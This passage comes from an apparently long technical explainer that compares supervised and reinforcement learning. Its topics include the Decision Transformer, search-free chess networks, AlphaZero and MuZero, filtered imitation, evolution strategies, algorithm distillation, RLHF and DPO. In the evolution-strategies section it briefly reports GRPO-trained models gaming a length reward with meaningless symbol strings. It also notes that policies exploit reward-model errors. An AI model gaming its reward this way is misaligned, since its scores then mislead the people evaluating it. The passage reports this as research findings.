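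Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favorable result for episodes that either succeed or fail. A policy that exactly imitates the actions in successful episodes never has a lower success rate than the policy that produced them, but the improvement can be tiny. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time, another succeeds 50.5% of the time, and the log contains both equally often, the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%.

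Russo also warns that defining success as a return above some threshold can conflict with the true objective. In the small example, if success means a return of at least 10, imitating success raises the success rate from 2.5% to 10%, as the theorem guarantees, but the average return falls from 1.75 to 1.

### Joining pieces of different episodes

Even without chance, the method can miss a good policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it gets close to the requested return under three conditions:

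- From every starting state, the requested return occurs in the log with at least some probability α.
- Actions have nearly fixed results, with at most a small probability ε of anything else happening.
- The request falls by the amount of each reward received.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, the bound is

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is zero and the requested return is the best achievable, the policy is optimal. But someone must know what return to request, and α can be extremely small. Suppose an episode consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, each right answer is worth one point, and the choices in the log were made at random. A return of 20 appears about once in a million episodes, although a few dozen episodes are enough to show the reward for each choice. Dynamic programming can use those rewards individually, whereas the Decision Transformer needs an example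 of an episode with a return of 20, unless its network generalizes well from lower returns.

For the same reason, the method generally can't join the good start of one episode to the good end of another. To remove chance from the small example, suppose that "gamble" always pays 2, and that the log combines episodes from two sources. In the first, the agent starts in S, chooses "short" or "long" equally often, and always chooses "gamble" after "long". In the second, the agent starts in M and always chooses "steady".

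The log contains both actions needed to earn 4, "long" and "steady", but never in the same episode. The highest return recorded from S is 2, and a request for 2 produces "long" and then "gamble". Q-learning on the same log finds the policy that earns 4, because its target for "long" uses the best estimate in M, regardless of which episode that estimate came from.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely, even on an easier version that a simpler return-conditioned network could solve. Its actions depend on the whole history, and no recorded history ran from the test's starting area to the goal. Methods based on dynamic programming did better on most of the D4RL datasets they tested. The Decision Transformer did best on a set of only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, where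 the data was good but covered few situations.

Chen and colleagues had reported some joining in a shortest-path problem. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, and 15.8% of the paths it generated combined pieces of different walks. However, that model chose a new target return at every point, favoring high ones, instead of starting with one requested return and reducing it along the way.

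*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea as a general fix. At each state, the system requests the highest return-to-go logged from that state, which it also learns by supervised learning. In the modified example, it would request 2 in S and choose "long", then request 4 in M and choose "steady". The paper proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that the standard way of making requests can produce.

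If "gamble" always gave a reward of 0 instead, this basic version would choose "short", because the best return recorded from S would be 1. Liu and colleagues also describe an extension that looks more steps ahead, and they prove that it can find the best policy the data supports. But fixing one weakness can bring back the other. In the original example, the highest return recorded from M is 10, so their rule would set a target return of 10 there, which leads to "gamble".

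*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists separate fixes for joining episodes and for handling chance. One of these fixes, QDT, runs Q-learning on the log and uses the resulting estimates to relabel the returns, so training again includes reinforcement learning updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls joining episodes the central limitation of the approach.

### Chess without search

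Strong chess programs normally search through many possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without this search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to rate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. Stockfish searches ahead to compute each rating, which is the estimated probability of winning after the move.

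Stockfish produced 15.3 billion ratings of moves in about 530 million positions, which would take a single Stockfish process about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the rating from the position and the move. To choose a move, a program has the network rate every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

In the small example, the corresponding labels are 1 for "short", 4 for "long", 4 for "steady" and 1 for "gamble". A network that learned these four numbers would choose "long" without predicting that M comes next. Whoever produced the labels would already have done the backward calculation.

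Memorization can't explain the network's play. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between several programs:

| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
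| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves. The supervised network was stronger than AlphaZero's value network but weaker than Leela's, so the results don't show that either kind of training is better. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs also differ in their inputs and training procedures.

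In fast games on Lichess, the supervised network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people often resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

Some of its weaknesses come from evaluating each position separately. The network doesn't receive earlier moves as input, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It also has trouble finishing won games. Stockfish's labels give every forced win a rating of 100%, whether it takes three moves or five, so the network may begin one winning plan and then switch to another. This sometimes led to a draw or even a loss.

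Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition. They also had the program check the position with Stockfish when the network estimated a win probability above 99% for each of its five best moves. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among the five. The program that earned the grandmaster rating therefore had some help from a chess engine that uses search, but only in positions it was already winning easily.

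### The source of the chess network's skill

The chess network never received a reinforcement learning update on chess, so it is a counterexample to the task-training claim, at a far higher level of skill than the Key-to-Door example. However, a chess engine had already worked out the answers it was trained on, and the network couldn't fully reproduce them. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine.

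A smaller network solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on ratings of every move, against 65.7% when trained only on Stockfish's best move. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of labels, since each position has about thirty legal moves to rate but only one best move.

The network is also a counterexample to the history claim only if Stockfish's training involved no reinforcement learning. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish's evaluation network learned from the ratings of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, which would involve no reinforcement learning. But Stockfish's developers acknowledge also using self-play data from the Leela Chess Zero project. An experiment that used labels from an older Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation function would avoid this problem.

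The same question leads to conflicting descriptions of BT4, one of Leela's networks, which plays at grandmaster level without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) places it in a family of models trained by self-play reinforcement learning. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes it as trained by supervised learning, because the network learned to reproduce a search's move preferences recorded in self-play games. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first covers the whole training history and the second only the updates to this network.

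In *Chessformer* (2026), networks trained on games from two kinds of search-assisted player reached almost the same strength. This suggests that the quality of the player supplying the answers matters far more than the type of network that player uses.

Supervised learning can therefore produce a good policy for a sequential problem, but the data must already contain the consequences of actions, or answers from a system that worked out those consequences. If a new problem has no such data, someone has to produce it first. Reinforcement learning can do that, but random play was enough for Key-to-Door, and Stockfish computed its chess ratings by search.

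## Cases on the border: AlphaZero, filtered imitation, evolution and learning in context

The chess network that learned from Stockfish's ratings was unlikely to become much stronger than Stockfish, because the ratings always came from the same engine. Suppose its developers had put the finished network inside an engine, used the resulting, stronger engine to rate new positions, and trained the next network on those ratings. Each round would still be supervised learning, but the ratings would keep improving, and the process as a whole would look much more like reinforcement learning.

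### AlphaZero and expert iteration

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero in roughly this way, without Stockfish or any other outside source of answers. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Training starts from random parameters and repeats the following loop:

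1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search prefers moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good predicted results, and that it has not yet tried often.
2. The program records how the search divided its simulations among the legal moves. These shares, π, also determine which move it plays.
3. At the end of the game, it records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
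4. It adjusts the network's parameters θ to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and uses the new network in later searches.

The adjustment reduces this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second trains the network to reproduce given answers, and the third keeps the parameters small. All three terms are standard in supervised learning, and someone who saw only the loss and a batch of positions couldn't tell that the answers came from the program's own games.

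In the small example, the loop might start with a network that gives every choice a probability of 0.5. Suppose the search in M spends nine of its ten simulations on "steady", and the network learns to copy those shares. The average return from M then rises from 2.5 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. In later games the network learns to predict this higher return, so a search from S compares 3.7 with the 1 for "short" and favors "long" more strongly. The network only copied and predicted, but the policy got better because the search improved on the network's choices every time.

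AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks. It lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at picking out the moves worth examining. It had no human games to copy, but during training it discovered and often played each of the twelve most popular human openings.

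AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo did copy people. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaGo initially learned from databases of games, and AlphaGo Zero later learned through self-play.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had described the general scheme earlier that year and named it expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast network that learns to imitate it. They measured the two halves of the loop separately in experiments with the board game Hex. After imitating a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that search, so imitation had made it about as good as the expert. When their strongest apprentice suggested moves to the search, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling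 the number of simulations instead won only 56%.

Anthony and his colleagues note that if the apprentice never improves the expert, a version of expert iteration reduces to DAgger, an imitation learning method in which the expert supplies answers for the situations the learner reaches. They describe expert iteration both as an extension of imitation learning and as a new reinforcement learning algorithm. Both descriptions are right, because imitation becomes reinforcement learning here only when the apprentice is used to improve the expert's search.

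AlphaZero clearly learns its value estimates by reinforcement learning, because it trains them to predict the result of the game. Results affect its move probabilities less directly, through the value estimates that guide the search. So AlphaZero is not a counterexample to the claim that an agent needs reinforcement learning on its task, even though its policy learned only by copying the search.

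### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what follows a move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The network also predicts move probabilities and future return from each hidden state, and the search uses only these predictions.

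Training compares the predictions with the rewards received, the share of the search given to each move, and the later results. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board or contain enough information to redraw it. Rewards and search results determine what MuZero's world model represents. V-JEPA 2-AC's world model also predicts learned representations instead of images, but those representations were learned from video without rewards.

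MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and set a new record average on 57 Atari games. By the end of training, it played the Atari games well even with a single simulation, which means choosing actions straight from the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this to mean that the network had absorbed the benefits of the search. When they removed the search and replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning in the game Ms. Pac-Man, the system learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suspect that the search gives a better training signal than Q-learning's targets, although one game is weak evidence.

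One version, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns its search on old games with the latest network, so the training targets can keep improving while the recorded games stay the same. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 431% for the best earlier method with that much data.

### Filtered imitation

A simpler way to improve a policy is to let it act, discard the episodes that went badly, and train it to imitate the rest. Developers do this with language models by collecting many answers to a question, keeping those that pass a check, and fine-tuning the model on them. This is usually called rejection sampling, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples.

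The training step looks like ordinary supervised learning, but it is also a policy gradient step. Let y be an episode or an answer, and let ∇ log π(y) be the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the two gradients side by side. The supervised gradient averages ∇ log π(y) over examples that somebody supplied. The policy gradient averages r × ∇ log π(y) over samples from the model itself, where r is the reward. Now suppose that r is 1 for an episode that passes the test and 0 for one that fails, and that m out of N episodes pass. The failures drop out of the sum:

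(1/N) Σ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ) = (m/N) × [ (1/m) Σ over passing episodes of ∇ log π(yᵢ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the gradient for imitating the passing episodes. The policy gradient is that gradient multiplied by the pass rate, m/N, so both move the parameters in the same direction.

The forty-episode log from the small example illustrates this. If the test is a return of at least 4, ten "steady" episodes and the one winning gamble pass. In all eleven, the policy chose "long", which had probability 0.5, so each episode pushes the preference for "long" up by 0.5. Imitation averages over the eleven episodes, for a push of 0.5. The policy gradient averages over all forty, for a push of 11 × 0.5 / 40 = 0.1375, which is 0.5 times the pass rate of 11/40. For "steady", ten pushes of +0.5 and one of −0.5 average to 0.41 under imitation and 0.11 under the policy gradient, in the same ratio.

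A system that copies the eleven episodes exactly will always choose "long" and will then choose "steady" ten times out of eleven. It earns (10 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 11 = 41/11, or about 3.7, compared with 1.75 for the system that produced the log. It falls short of the 4 it would earn by always choosing "steady" after "long" because it also copies the lucky gamble.

The two methods match exactly only for a step taken from the policy that generated the episodes. Further training on the same eleven episodes can't raise the expected return past 3.7. But if the system acts again with its new policy and filters the new episodes, "steady" always passes and a gamble passes one time in ten, so each round multiplies the odds of "steady" against "gamble" by about ten. The odds rise from 10:1 to 100:1 and then 1,000:1, and the expected return rises to 3.97 and then 3.997. Each round is supervised learning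 on selected examples, but repeated rounds improve the policy as a policy gradient algorithm would.

When there are many questions instead of one problem, the factor m/N starts to matter, because it differs between questions. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several training methods with right-or-wrong rewards all increase some function of t, the model's chance of answering correctly:

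| Method | What it increases, averaged over questions |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method | t |
| Rejection sampling | roughly log t |
| GRPO | roughly arcsin √t |

GRPO is a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The logarithm puts much more weight on hard questions. Raising t from 1% to 2% increases log t about 35 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. *ANCORA* (2026) uses this weighting deliberately, dividing by the number of successes rather than the number of attempts, so a single success in eight attempts counts eight times as much.

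Small choices in the procedure can undo this. According to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), a fixed number of attempts per question tends to fill the training set with answers to easy questions. If a model attempts two questions a hundred times each, with a 50% chance of passing on one and a 1% chance on the other, about 50 of the 51 passing answers will be to the easier question. Pooling all 51 restores the weighting of REINFORCE.

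In these respects, filtering differs from policy gradient methods about as much as they differ from one another. The results are often close too. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on answers that earned a positive reward, was competitive with GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks. Filtering gives up the ability to learn from failures, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* treats as a trade-off. Training that pushes down a bad answer's probability can keep lowering its logarithm without limit and ruin the model. When bad answers are left out, the objective has an upper bound and training is stable.

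A person can also be the filter. Someone who selects good answers for a fine-tuning set is giving rewards of 1 and 0, often to answers that somebody else wrote. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that imitating successful examples raises a lower bound on the policy's success rate. The proof uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is an episode's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The two sides are equal only when u is 1, so the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. In the forty-episode log, the bound and the success rate both begin at 27.5%. After copying, the success rate is 92%, but the bound guarantees only 57%.

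### Evolution strategies

Policy gradient methods try different actions and strengthen the ones that paid off. Evolution strategies instead try different parameters. The algorithm makes N copies of a system, adds random noise εₙ to the parameters of each, lets every copy perform the task, and records its return Rₙ. It then moves the original parameters towards the copies that did well:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Rₙ εₙ

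In the small example, the parameters are the preferences for "long" and "steady", which begin level with the alternatives. Four copies cover every combination of raising or lowering each preference by 1. These are their average returns over many episodes:

| "Long" | "Steady" | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.60 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.59 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.59 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.22 |

For "long", the formula gives (2.60 + 1.59 − 1.59 − 1.22) / 4 = 0.35, close to the exact policy gradient of 0.375, even though the calculation doesn't use the actions the copies took. Smaller noise would bring the estimate closer to the gradient.

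Sutton and Barto accept that evolutionary methods can solve reinforcement learning problems. They think these methods can work well when good policies are common or easy to find, or when there is plenty of time to search, and that they have an advantage when a system can't observe the full state of its environment. But their book is about learning during interaction, and an evolutionary method holds each policy fixed until its trial is over. It ignores which states the policy visited and which actions it chose, so it can give credit for moves that never occurred. A copy with a raised preference for "steady" might choose "short" in every episode, and the update would still credit "steady" with the return. Sutton and Barto expect methods that use the details of each episode to be more efficient in many cases.

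Evolution strategies and policy gradient methods are mathematically similar. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) writes the evolutionary gradient as the average of f(x) ∇ log π(x | θ), where x is a perturbed set of parameters and f(x) is its score. This is the policy gradient formula, except that it samples parameters instead of actions. The paper also proves that the update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough relative to the number of parameters.

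Researchers long assumed that random search over billions of parameters would be hopeless. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on seven language models that already followed instructions, with only thirty copies per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each copy always wrote its most likely answer, so all the exploration came from changes to the parameters. These are the accuracies for five of the models, with the better of two settings for GRPO:

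| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Every method used the same number of scored training answers. Qiu and colleagues also tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but used a single setting for their own method, which makes the comparison more convincing.

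In another test, they rewarded a model for giving answers as short as a reference answer. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well. Evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an exploit rarely survives when the method averages over many slightly different copies of the model, but they still lack direct evidence for this explanation. The test covered one model and one narrow reward, so it only weakly supports a general claim about safety.

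Sarkar and colleagues made the method much faster with a system called EGGROLL. For each layer, it multiplies two thin tables of random numbers instead of generating a full one. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy rather than about 16.8 million. On Countdown, EGGROLL brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model RWKV-7 to 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. RWKV's design suits this kind of parallel testing, and EGGROLL could run 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which have a more common architecture, so it is doubtful that the large gaps Qiu and colleagues found will hold up generally. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since halved the number of evaluations needed per random direction, and report gains over EGGROLL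 in eleven of fourteen tests with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch to predict the next character of text. The score was prediction accuracy, and no action had consequences. With over a million copies per update, the model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by the usual method on equally small batches, but training took about 180 times as much computation. Whether the algorithm performs supervised learning or something very like reinforcement learning therefore depends on the score.

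### Learning in context

In AlphaZero, filtered imitation and evolution strategies, outcomes change the parameters. A system can also get better at a task by trial and error while its parameters stay fixed, if its network has learned how to learn.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many related tasks and recorded every episode, from the clumsy first ones to the skilled last ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it, including those from earlier episodes. Training used the same loss as next-word prediction. Unlike the Decision Transformer, the model was not given a target return.

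The small example suggests why prediction is enough. Suppose the saved histories come from two versions of the problem, one in which "steady" gives a reward of 4 and one in which it gives 0.5. The learner tries "steady" in both versions, but keeps choosing it in the first and soon gives it up in the second. A model can predict the later actions only from the reward that followed the early ones. When that model acts in a new episode, it will also keep choosing "steady" if the reward was 4 and drop it if the reward was 0.5.

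One of the test tasks, Dark Room, has an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The player knows its own position and gets a reward only at the goal, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The transformer explored, found the goal and returned to it in later episodes, with no change to its parameters. A harder task had an invisible key and an invisible door, with 6,561 possible arrangements. The transformer performed almost perfectly on arrangements that were mostly new to it.

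Two comparisons support the idea that the model had learned how to learn. A transformer trained only on expert episodes failed to explore or improve in most of the tasks, because its data contained no examples of an agent improving. The context also had to be long enough to show progress, and the model needed two to four episodes in it to learn a nearly optimal method.

The transformer even needed fewer steps to learn than the algorithms it had copied. One reason is that those algorithms ran many players in parallel, while each saved history followed a single player. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a single player's history, the transformer again learned faster than its source. Each episode in its training data reflected ten more episodes of learning than the one before.

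PromptPO (2026) also put returns into the context of a language model with fixed parameters, but on the random grid worlds its best program appeared before the model received any feedback. It is therefore weaker evidence of learning from reward in context than the Dark Room results.

These systems complicate Sutton's complaint that language models don't change when something unexpected happens to them. A model trained by Algorithm Distillation does change its behavior in response to surprising rewards. However, its context holds only a limited number of recent steps, so it eventually loses what it learned from earlier ones, and clearing the context returns it to its original behavior. It receives no reinforcement learning updates, but it was trained on records of other systems learning from reward.

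### Properties that matter more than the label

The form of a training step is a poor guide to the kind of system it produces, since the same supervised loss can copy a fixed engine or drive AlphaZero's self-improvement. We can tell more from what generates the data, whether training favors behaviors based on their outcomes, and how far the system's behavior can move from what it first copied.

| Method | Who generates the data | How outcomes select behavior | What limits change |
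|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Stockfish's ratings | People and a fixed engine | Only inside the engine's search | The engine's skill |
| AlphaZero | Each new version of itself | Results train the values that guide its search | Which moves the search tries |
| Filtered imitation, one round | Whoever produced the log | A test decides which episodes to copy | The episodes in the log |
| Filtered imitation, repeated | Each new version of itself | The same test, applied to new episodes | What the current model sometimes does |
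| Evolution strategies | Altered copies of itself | Returns weight the changes to parameters | What small changes to parameters can produce |
| Algorithm Distillation | Other learning systems, then itself at run time | Rewards in the context change later actions | The ways of learning in its training data |

The source of the data matters because it determines what training can reinforce. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) states that in supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the data determines which answers the training covers, whatever the current model would do. When a model generates its own data, each improvement changes what it tries next. This is how repeated filtering with the same test got from 3.7 to almost 4 in the small example.

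A system that generates its own data is still limited by its starting policy. If the policy in the small example never chose "steady", filtering couldn't introduce it, because there would be no such episodes to keep. A language model that almost never gets an answer right has the same problem. Qiu and colleagues give this as the reason PPO and GRPO could hardly improve the smallest Qwen model. They think that changing the parameters directly can produce better models to continue from, even when the original model's answers provide nothing to learn from. AlphaZero avoids the problem through search, which can find good moves to which its network assigns a low probability.

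Researchers can also measure how far a model has moved from the original by comparing the probabilities that the two assign to the same answers. In the test with short answers, the best evolved model and the best GRPO model earned nearly the same reward, 0.92 and 0.91, but the GRPO model had moved about twice as far on average, although its four runs varied widely. Two methods that start from the same model and select for the same outcome can apparently change it by quite different amounts.

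## Reinforcement learning algorithms on one-step problems: training chatbots from human preferences

Training chatbots from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people like and subtracts a penalty for how far the model has moved from its starting point. It often uses PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that researchers also use to control simulated robots. A robot acts many times and its surroundings respond each time, but the chatbot receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score.

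### From rankings to rewards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, mostly written by the model from step 1. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
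3. The team trained a second language model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
4. The model from step 1 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the model's parameters to raise the scores.

Only the last step uses reinforcement learning. The third is supervised learning, with the contractors' choices as the answers to predict. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the training assumes that

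P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often people will prefer one answer to another from the difference between the answers' rewards. If two answers have rewards of 4 and 1, people should prefer the first about 95% of the time. Adding 100 to every reward would not change the predictions.

Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time. That is fairly good, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But a reward model is still an imperfect prediction, and a policy trained against it can exploit its errors, as planners exploit errors in a world model. The reward in step 4 therefore includes a penalty:

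R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is twice as likely under π as under π_ref receives a penalty of 0.69β.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

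### One answer, one step

Ouyang and colleagues call their setting "a bandit environment". A bandit problem, named after slot machines, consists of one choice and one reward, like the small example with state M deleted. The chatbot's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

This matters even for a model that will later hold long conversations. If a user asks how to install a program without naming their operating system, asking which one they use doesn't solve the problem, but it makes a better answer possible later, just as "long" gives no reward but leads to M. One-step training strengthens the clarifying question only if the contractor comparing the replies looks ahead and values what the question will lead to, as Stockfish looked ahead for the chess network.

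### Each word as an action

Many papers describe the same training as a sequential problem. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each token is an action that is added to the state. A 300-token answer is then an episode of 300 steps, and early choices affect later ones, because an answer that begins with "yes" has to continue differently from one that begins with "no".

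But these transitions add no new information, since each one only appends the token the model just chose. All the randomness is in the model's own choices, so deciding token by token can't get more reward than choosing a complete answer at the start.

The same is true of the small example. Its two choices amount to a single choice among three plans ("short", "long" then "steady", and "long" then "gamble"), with average returns of 1, 4 and 1. Now suppose that a light in M shows whether the gamble will win. A system that checks the light can gamble in the one episode in ten when it will win and choose "steady" in the others, for an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, while the best plan fixed in advance averages 4. A model that is only writing text never receives new information of this kind partway through.

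The basic policy gradient is also the same under both descriptions. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Multiplying the gradient of the left side by the reward treats the answer as one action. Multiplying the gradient of each term on the right by the same reward treats each token as an action, and the total gradient is the same.

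The descriptions lead to different algorithms only when a method evaluates unfinished answers. PPO usually trains an additional network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps. REINFORCE, which gives the whole answer one score, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across the models and datasets they tested. Within PPO, the more the training relied on predictions for partial answers, the lower the reward it reached. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates are less noisy than those of a robot controller that starts from random parameters.

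Current practice mixes the two descriptions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many implementations of GRPO score the answer as a whole but apply the penalty to each token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out a similar inconsistency in the usual PPO setup, which learns its reward as if the answer were one action and then optimizes token by token. The paper also shows that the token-level view has some practical use. With a model trained on preferences, keeping several partial answers and extending the most probable ones gave better results than ordinary generation. So an answer has internal structure that a search can use, even though no environment responds while the model writes it.

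### The best policy under the penalty

With one step and this penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β).

If three equally likely answers have rewards of 1, 4 and 1, the same values as the three plans above, and β is 2, their weights are e^0.5 = 1.65, e² = 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to 10.69. The best policy gives the answers with probabilities of about 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15.

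The best policy gives a worse answer almost a third of the time because removing that randomness would lower its score. Always giving the second answer would earn a reward of 4 but incur a penalty of 2 × log 3 = 2.2, for a net score of 1.8, compared with 2 for the starting model and 2.54 for the mixture. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but here the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. With β at 0.5, the second answer's probability would be 99.5%, and with β at 10 it would be only 40%.

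The formula also shows how much the result depends on the starting model. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Suppose there are only two answers, and the better one has a reward of 4 and a starting probability of 1%, while the other has a reward of 1. With β = 2, the best policy raises the probability of the better answer to only 4.3%.

### Direct Preference Optimization

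Nobody can normally use the formula directly, because computing Z(x) means adding up a term for every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. They solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B becomes

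σ( β log( π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) )

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model until this expression predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible. This is a classification task with two options per example. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't write any answers during training.

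In the example with three answers, people prefer the second to the first in 95.3% of comparisons. σ gives that rate when the quantity inside it is 3. With β = 2 and equal starting probabilities, the second answer must therefore be e^1.5 = 4.48 times as likely as the first. It must also be 4.48 times as likely as the third, so the probabilities are again 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15.

Two chatbots could therefore have identical policies even though only one was trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as existing methods, including RLHF with PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, got better results than DPO with a variant of REINFORCE that compares several new answers to the same prompt.

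### Where the equivalence breaks down

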